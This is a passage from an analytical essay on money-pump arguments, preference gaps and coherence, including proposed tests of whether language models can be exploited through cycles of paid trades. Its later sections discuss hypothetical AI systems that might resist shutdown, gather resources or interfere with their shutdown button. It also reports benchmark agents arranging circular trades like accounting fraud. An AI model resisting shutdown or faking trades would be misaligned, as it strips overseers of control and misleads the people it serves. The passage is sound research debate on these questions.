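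A preference for the first option is also easy to exploit. Suppose A and B are each worth $10 to an agent, but whichever is listed first seems worth $2 more. An exploiter lists B first when the agent holds A, and A first when it holds B. Each swap looks like a gain of $2, so the exploiter can charge almost $4 for trading the agent from A to B and back. A trading margin of $2 would prevent this.

Buchanan and Foster argue that a preference for one position does no economic harm when the options are identical, since the agent gets the same thing either way. That is true of a single choice, but not of a series of swaps with fees. They also average most of their measurements over both orders of the options, which removes the effect of position, but an exploiter would use only the order that suited him.

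*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests deciding whether to keep a bias by how well it works in practice. By that standard, the tendencies measured so far look like poor protection against anyone who controls how offers reach the agent, though they might still help against careless or random offers.

### How to test whether someone can pump a model

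Nobody seems to have published an experiment that offers a language model a cycle of trades with fees and records whether it pays, stops or refuses. Several experiments come close:

- Buchanan and Foster checked whether models ranked sets of three portfolios consistently. On an index where 1 means no cycles, scores ranged from 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and two others. They point out that a trader could exploit a cycle, but they didn't offer the models any trades. Each portfolio had only an expected return and a level of risk, so options with more features might produce more cycles.
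- *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a test that counts cycles in a model's choices and then asks the model whether it wants to remove one.
- *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) measures whether bets could exploit models' stated beliefs. It warns that larger models may look more coherent partly because they give confident but degenerate answers, which its measure of exploitability can't distinguish from real coherence.
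- In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents under pressure to meet targets set up circular trades themselves, as in some accounting frauds. Nobody was trying to pump them.

In a direct test, a researcher could first find a cycle in a model's choices, randomizing the order and labels of the options. She would then give the model one of the options and some money, and offer swaps around the cycle for a small fee. She would announce the whole series of offers in advance in some runs, as the usual definition of a money pump requires, and reveal them one at a time in others.

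She would also need some harmless offers, because a model that turns down every swap would pass the test even if it also turned down free improvements. The report's defenses would produce different patterns:

| Agent's rule | Free swap of A for A+ | Paid cycle in one conversation | Paid cycle across separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every trade | Refuses | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
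| Keep the holding unless it strictly prefers the offer | Accepts | Keeps paying | Keeps paying |
| Stop when a holding repeats | Accepts | Pays for one lap | Keeps paying if it has no record of earlier trades |
| Trade only above a large enough margin | Refuses if the improvement is small | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

The last column matters because many agents start each conversation without memory of earlier ones. An exploiter could make one offer per conversation, and an agent that relies on noticing the cycle would see only one reasonable trade each time. The researcher could repeat these runs with a written record of past trades to see whether memory alone stops the losses.

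She should also try the Upfront Money Pump, in which the agent pays at the first offer because it predicts its own later choices. A model that reasons carefully might avoid the ordinary cycle but still pay here, while one that considers only the current offer would refuse to pay for something it already had.

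## Are exploitation-proof agents coherent in disguise?

Suppose a language model passes all of these tests. It turns down every paid cycle, including the Upfront Money Pump, and still accepts free improvements. One might conclude that it has been maximizing a fixed utility function all along. Whether that follows depends on what it takes for a utility function to describe an agent, and people who argue about it often have different claims in mind:

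- Someone can write down a utility function over whole histories, including every trade made or refused, that the agent's behavior maximizes.
- There is a fixed ranking of the things the agent can hold, and no trade it accepts moves it down that ranking.
- The agent starts with gaps in its preferences but eventually acts as if it had none.

### A utility function for any behavior

Any behavior maximizes some utility function over histories. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this old observation to argue that we can't predict anything about what an agent will do from knowing only that it maximizes expected utility. Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) illustrates the observation with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it makes and 0 to any other.

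The same trick works for any rule that tells an agent what to do after each possible history, including rules that sometimes let it pick at random. If a history has utility 1 when the agent did only what the rule allowed and 0 otherwise, following the rule guarantees the highest possible utility.

This makes even the first candidate coherent. We can say she most wanted an afternoon in which she paid the dean three times and went home with contract A. Grace compares her to someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited that traveler if she wanted to see Paris. The candidate got nothing from holding contract C for a minute, but a utility function over histories can treat the two cases alike. Such a function exists whether or not an agent loses money, so we learn nothing by finding one for an agent that nobody can pump.

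Gustafsson blocks the trick by letting us distinguish outcomes only by differences that it can be rational to care about. On his view, it can't be rational for the candidate to care about having lost the chance to keep A for free, so her preferences are still cyclic.

The limit seems to give the wrong result for a coffee drinker who can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. She should arguably be indifferent between cups she can't tell apart by taste, and all three cups would then count as the same outcome. Gustafsson answers that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, because only the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three.

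He also applies the limit to Maurice, who prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. Maurice may reasonably care about being a coward, so staying home out of cowardice is a different outcome from staying home for some other reason. But he cannot reasonably care about which trip he turned down as such. If he would still rather go mountaineering when he could stay home without being a coward, his preferences are cyclic, and an exploiter can pump him.

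To apply this limit, we have to decide what it is rational to care about. Someone who only wants to predict an agent can use a weaker limit, which is to describe outcomes the same way in every situation. The twitching creature's utility function is useless for prediction because nobody can write it down until they know how the creature will twitch.

The weaker limit is enough to show that some agents are not coherent in disguise. Suppose the first candidate is resolute and plans to swap A for C, swap C for B, and stop. She then refuses the dean's offer of A− for B, but she would accept it if A− and B were the only contracts she had ever seen. Elliott Thornley points out that no utility function fits both choices, since B would need a higher value than A− in the first case and a lower value in the second.

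### A ranking underneath the trades

An agent that ignores the past is different. If nobody can pump it, there is always a fixed set of values underneath its trades. Let P(x, y) be the most that the agent would pay to swap x for y, with a negative number if someone would have to pay it. Suppose that this price depends only on x and y, and that there are finitely many options. An exploiter can profit if the prices around some loop add up to more than zero. If there is no such loop, we can give every option a value v so that:

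P(x, y) ≤ v(y) − v(x) for every x and y

To prove this, let v(x) be the most an exploiter could collect by leading the agent to x from any starting point, or zero if no route to x makes him money. This amount is finite because no loop makes him money. After collecting v(x), he can collect another P(x, y) by moving the agent from x to y. So v(y) is at least v(x) + P(x, y), which is the formula.

The agent therefore never pays more for a swap than it is worth according to v. An ordinary maximizer will pay the full amount, but a protected agent may pay less, and the difference is its reluctance to trade.

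But v needn't be the agent's own utility function. Suppose the second candidate would want $1,000 to swap her research post for the teaching post and $1,000 to swap back. Then v fits as long as it puts the two posts within $1,000 of each other, so it could make the teaching post worth $900 more or $900 less. If she were maximizing the first of these functions, she would pay up to $900 for a swap she in fact refuses to make for free. An agent that never trades at any price fits every v.

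We could try to describe her as a maximizer who values the two posts equally but would pay up to $1,000 to avoid changing her kind of work. That explains the same prices, and if she really dislikes the change, even Gustafsson's limit allows this description.

The dean could tell the two explanations apart by announcing that anyone who takes the teaching post can immediately swap it for a research post that pays $20 more. If each change costs the academic $1,000, she should refuse the first swap. If she merely can't rank the posts, she has no reason to turn down the $20, and Thornley's rule would lead her to accept the first swap.

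### Two people and a pizza

Wentworth's committee, in which every member can veto a trade, has a ranking like this underneath it, but no single utility function describes what it does. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such a committee wouldn't stay that way. Their example is a pizza that John and David have to share. The numbers are how much each likes the toppings:

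| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

John and David swap their pizza for another only if both agree. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. Like the second candidate's refusals to trade, these vetoes can't mean that the pair is indifferent, because mushroom would then be as good as pepperoni.

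Both could do better by giving up some of their vetoes. Suppose there is a 25% chance that they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy for it, and a 75% chance that they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 75% | 0% | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.50 | 2.25 |
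| John gives up his, and David gives up his with a chance of one in three | 0% | 75% | 25% | 1.50 | 2.75 |

David wouldn't sign the first contract, because he would lose too much anchovy. The second contract uses a lottery to keep the chance of anchovy at 75%. It also replaces all the mushroom with pepperoni, which both of them prefer.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. If no three options form this pattern, the options fall into tiers. The agent prefers everything in a higher tier to everything in a lower one and has no preference within a tier, so numbering the tiers gives a utility function. They conclude that an agent will have a reason to keep changing its preferences until a utility function can represent them.

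John and David's joint utility function depends on how they bargain. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the members and the committee all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the committee is indifferent whenever every member is, then the committee's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If John's weight is 1 and David's is w, the committee's utility is 3 + 2w for pepperoni, 2 + w for mushroom, and 1 + 3w for anchovy. The committee ranks the toppings as John does when w is below ½ and as David does when w is above 2. Between those values, it ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second, and mushroom third, which differs from both members' rankings.

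Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several gaps in the argument. John and David must expect the same offers, or they may not find a lottery that both like. They also have to be shortsighted when they vote on a swap but farsighted when they write the contract.

Bargaining can fail too. If only John knows how much he dislikes anchovy, he may exaggerate to get better terms, as the biased sellers and buyers did when they lost trades by being too tough. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when both sides have private information, no voluntary scheme can in general secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

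Even if the contract works, it shows only that the committee had a reason to become coherent, not that it already was. Gustafsson counts any escape that changes the agent's preferences as a victory for the money-pump argument, and the contract would be such an escape.

### Does an agent with gaps need a contract?

Thornley replied that John and David need a contract only because they consider one swap at a time. Suppose a single agent has the same gaps in its preferences and knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. If it follows Thornley's rule, it won't keep the mushroom pizza when it can get pepperoni, so it accepts the first swap without a contract. If it doesn't know about the second swap, it won't know it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

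On his account, filling the gaps in an agent's preferences helps only when the agent is shortsighted and something farsighted chooses its preferences. A designer or evolution might do this, but even a designer needs to know which offers the agent is likely to receive.

Suppose the agent must choose A or B. In half of all cases, choosing B leads to an offer of A+, and in the other half, choosing A leads to an offer of B+. If the agent picks A with probability p, it misses a sure improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 50% whatever p is, so giving it a firm preference for A or B doesn't help. If the first kind of case occurs 60% of the time, the designer can reduce the misses to 40% by making the agent always choose B. Teaching it to look ahead would prevent all the misses.

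Wentworth answered that looking ahead isn't enough, because John and David don't know when they are offered anchovy whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. He thinks Thornley's defense works because philosophers' decision trees are small and the agent knows every branch. In a world with many possible trades, he expects that agents would again face pressure to fill the gaps in their preferences.

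Thornley replied that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as a gamble. If the second candidate can't rank A against a gamble that yields either B or A+, she may choose either option.

This can seem too permissive. If she keeps A and the dean would have offered A+, she has done worse than she could have. If he wouldn't have offered it, she has missed only B, which she doesn't rank below A. So perhaps she should always prefer an option that is better than the alternative in some cases and unranked against it in the rest.

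Thornley shows that this principle would give her cyclic preferences. Consider four gambles on one coin toss:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Why it would beat the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B is better than B− on heads |
| 2 | B− | A+ | A+ is better than A on tails |
| 3 | A | A | A is better than A− on heads |
| 4 | A− | B+ | B+ is better than B on tails, so it beats gamble 1 |

In each comparison, she can't rank the results on the other side of the coin. The principle would therefore make her prefer gamble 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1. If she adopted it to avoid missing a gain, she would become easier to exploit than she was with her gaps alone.

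Wentworth's other objection, that nothing makes the agent want to keep its gaps, is harder to answer. In all of Thornley's examples, the agent does equally well with or without them.

Thornley accepts that this is a serious limitation. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to resist coming to prefer y, because it would then choose something it now likes less. But if it can't rank x and y, acquiring a preference for x only leads it to choose x, which it doesn't mind. He mentions an argument by Tim L. Williamson that filling one gap in an agent's preferences can lead to other choices that the agent does mind, but he wasn't convinced by the short version. So an agent may be able to keep its gaps without losing money and still give them up easily.

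### Permitted choices and actual choices

If an agent defends itself by remembering the options it has turned down, each refusal limits what it may choose later. After enough choices, it might act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen examines this effect, which is known as trammelling.

Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows in advance what it may face. He compares it to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. The walk hasn't taken away any choice it had when it set out.

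An example based on one of Petersen's shows how this differs from having complete preferences. Suppose an agent can't rank apples against oranges, even when a few cents are added to one of them. It chooses first between an apple alone and an orange plus 10 cents, then between an apple plus 10 cents and an orange alone. It keeps what it picks each time.

| First choice | Second choice | Allowed? | Ranking that would explain it |
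|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple + 10¢ | Yes | An apple is worth at least 10 cents more than an orange |
| Orange + 10¢ | Apple + 10¢ | Yes | The two fruits are worth within 10 cents of each other |
| Orange + 10¢ | Orange | Yes | An orange is worth at least 10 cents more than an apple |
| Apple | Orange | No | None, since the opposite choices give the same fruit and 20 cents more |

Some complete ranking always explains what the agent does in a single run through these offers. The same is true of any series of offers whose outcomes are certain, because the agent ends with something that no other available result beats, and some complete ranking puts that result first. But no single ranking allows the behavior in both the first row and the third, and this agent might behave in either way.

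Wentworth didn't think this removed the problem. In his view, the agent picks a complete ranking at the start and acts on it from then on, so Petersen has only moved all the trammelling to the first moment. People who deal with the agent care about what it does, so it doesn't help them much that it could have done something else.

Petersen replied that one choice doesn't reveal a ranking. An agent that picks B from A, A+ and B may pick A+ the next time it faces the same three options. It also won't pay to change its chances of getting A+ rather than B.

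Suppose an agent refuses to pay $1 to move 10 percentage points of probability from A to B, or from B to A. If it has complete preferences and maximizes expected value in dollars, the values of A and B differ by at most $10. B plus $50 is then worth at least $40 more than A, so the agent would pay up to $4 to move 10 percentage points from A to B plus $50. An agent with incomplete preferences and a wide enough preferential gap between A and B would still pay nothing.

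Once the agent has adopted a plan, Wentworth's description correctly predicts its remaining choices in that series. Petersen's correctly predicts what the agent would do if it started again, and what it would pay to influence its chances.

The difference matters for Thornley's proposal about AI systems. He wants a system to have no preference about when it is shut down, so that it won't spend resources on pressing its shutdown button or stopping people from pressing it. Wentworth fears that such a system would adopt a plan in which the button is pressed, or one in which it isn't, and then defend that plan. Petersen agrees that preference gaps alone wouldn't prevent this and says that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions.

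An agent may also trade across a preferential gap to reach something better. If it can swap A for B and then B for A+, Petersen's rule doesn't let it keep A. Suppose the button is pressed in B but not in A or A+. The agent would then have a reason to leave A, although it has no preference between A and B. Petersen points out that it remains free to end with either B or A+. This may not reassure someone who hoped the gap would keep the agent from touching the button.

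Trammelling does occur when offers are unexpected. If the second candidate has swapped A for B and the dean then unexpectedly offers A−, her memory of A determines her choice, which her preferences alone left open.

Petersen proves a limit on this. Suppose the options fall into classes, such as research jobs and teaching jobs, and the agent can rank any two options within a class but never two from different classes. Then the agent always remains free to choose between the best options in each class, however many surprises it meets.

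But the proof doesn't cover the second candidate if her gap is only $1,000 wide. She could rank a research post with an extra $5,000 against both A and B even though she can't rank A against B, so her options don't fall into separate classes.

### Do losses push AI systems toward coherence?

The argument about shutdown is part of an older argument about what capable AI systems will be like. In 2007, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility theory from the need to avoid vulnerabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that an agent that doesn't waste what it values must look like an expected-utility maximizer. If they are right, we can expect capable systems to maximize expected utility, and perhaps to gather resources and resist shutdown to achieve their goals.

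Thornley argues that the theorems people cite for this don't establish it:

| Theorem | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms have an expected-utility representation | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book theorems | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to a sure loss | Any limit on preferences |
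| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Both losses and preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being beaten by another exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which it assumes |

He also finds that Omohundro's derivation overlooks completeness. That leaves money-pump arguments, and Thornley's rule is meant to answer the money-pump arguments for completeness. Gustafsson acknowledges that his arguments for the other axioms assume completeness.

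One critic replied that such theorems exist and proved a small one: if an agent has a fixed price for every swap, and nobody can make money by leading it around a cycle of swaps, then it can't be willing to pay for every swap in a cycle. The critic thought Thornley's complaint was about summaries that leave out an assumption.

But the dispute is about the missing assumption. With fixed prices and no profitable loops, we can derive only the set of values v from earlier, and an agent that never trades satisfies that too. The critic agreed that coherence arguments alone can't show that AI is dangerous.

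Adam Bales reaches a similar conclusion by denying that avoiding exploitation requires maximizing expected utility. Trade refusal, status-quo bias and similar defenses support him, though some only in a weak sense. If an agent's margin is large enough, every trade it accepts gets it something it values more, so anyone who knows its values can rule out many of the things it might do.

Grace thinks critics such as Shah prove less than they seem to, because a utility function may fit an agent's behavior without fitting its real preferences. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that offers less than the original $5 one. A utility function that values this exact series of purchases would fit the assistant's behavior,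 but if the assistant really wants to save the user money and get a good membership, it has a reason to change.

She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but we would expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

According to Grace, an incoherent agent can come under pressure to become coherent. It may reform itself, its makers may correct it, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. She guesses that an agent that became coherent would keep values close to its original ones. If it values a red ball at anything from 10 to 15 blue balls, it is more likely to settle on 12 than to start wanting some strange sequence of purchases. It would also waste less effort working against itself, so it would pursue its goals more effectively.

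She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. People still violate the independence axiom after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though engineers have sometimes done in a few years what took evolution far longer. She is also unsure whether a truly incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to become coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes only that there is "non-zero pressure" toward coherence on agents that are already somewhat goal-directed.

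A simple defense should weaken this pressure. If the gym assistant refused any change that didn't clearly benefit its user, it would stop losing money, and its makers would have less reason to repair its preferences. The pressure from missed gains would remain. It could still be strong for a system that receives many good offers and competes with others that accept them, but it would be weak for one that mostly receives offers meant to exploit it.

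Someone may also build an agent with complete preferences for reasons unrelated to losses. According to another reply to Petersen, his rule does protect an agent with gaps in its preferences, but anyone who can build such an agent could just as easily build one without gaps, which needs no special rule. If that is right, agents with incomplete preferences may be rare unless their makers want the gaps, as Thornley does.

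### What each defense leaves in place

The table shows what remains of each agent's preferences once the defense is working. It describes outcomes by what the agent ends up with, since otherwise every agent would count as coherent.

| Defense | What lies underneath | Axiom still broken |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every trade | Whatever preferences the agent had before; its refusals fit any ranking | Whichever ones those preferences broke |
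| Stop when a holding repeats | A preference cycle, which the agent leaves after one lap | Transitivity |
| Look ahead, with cyclic preferences | A preference cycle, which still costs the agent money in the Upfront pump | Transitivity |
| Keep the current holding unless something is strictly better | Acyclic preferences with gaps, which fit many complete rankings | Completeness |
| Keep to a plan, with cyclic preferences | A plan, but no ranking that explains the agent's choices in other situations | Transitivity |
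| Keep to a plan, like the holder of the two-stage lottery ticket | A ranking of the prospects open at the start | Independence |
| Remember rejected options or plans, with gaps in preferences | A partial ranking; some complete ranking fits each series of choices, but none fits them all | Completeness |
| Consider only some alternatives to what one owns, as in Masatlioglu and Ok's model | One utility function, which rises with every trade | None when the agent owns nothing; otherwise completeness, and sometimes transitivity |
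| Trade only above a margin as large as one's biggest error | True values, which rise with every trade | Transitivity if every perceived gain counts as a preference; completeness if only gains above the margin do |
| Foresee one's own changes of preference | A complete ranking each day, but no single ranking for every day | None on any one day |
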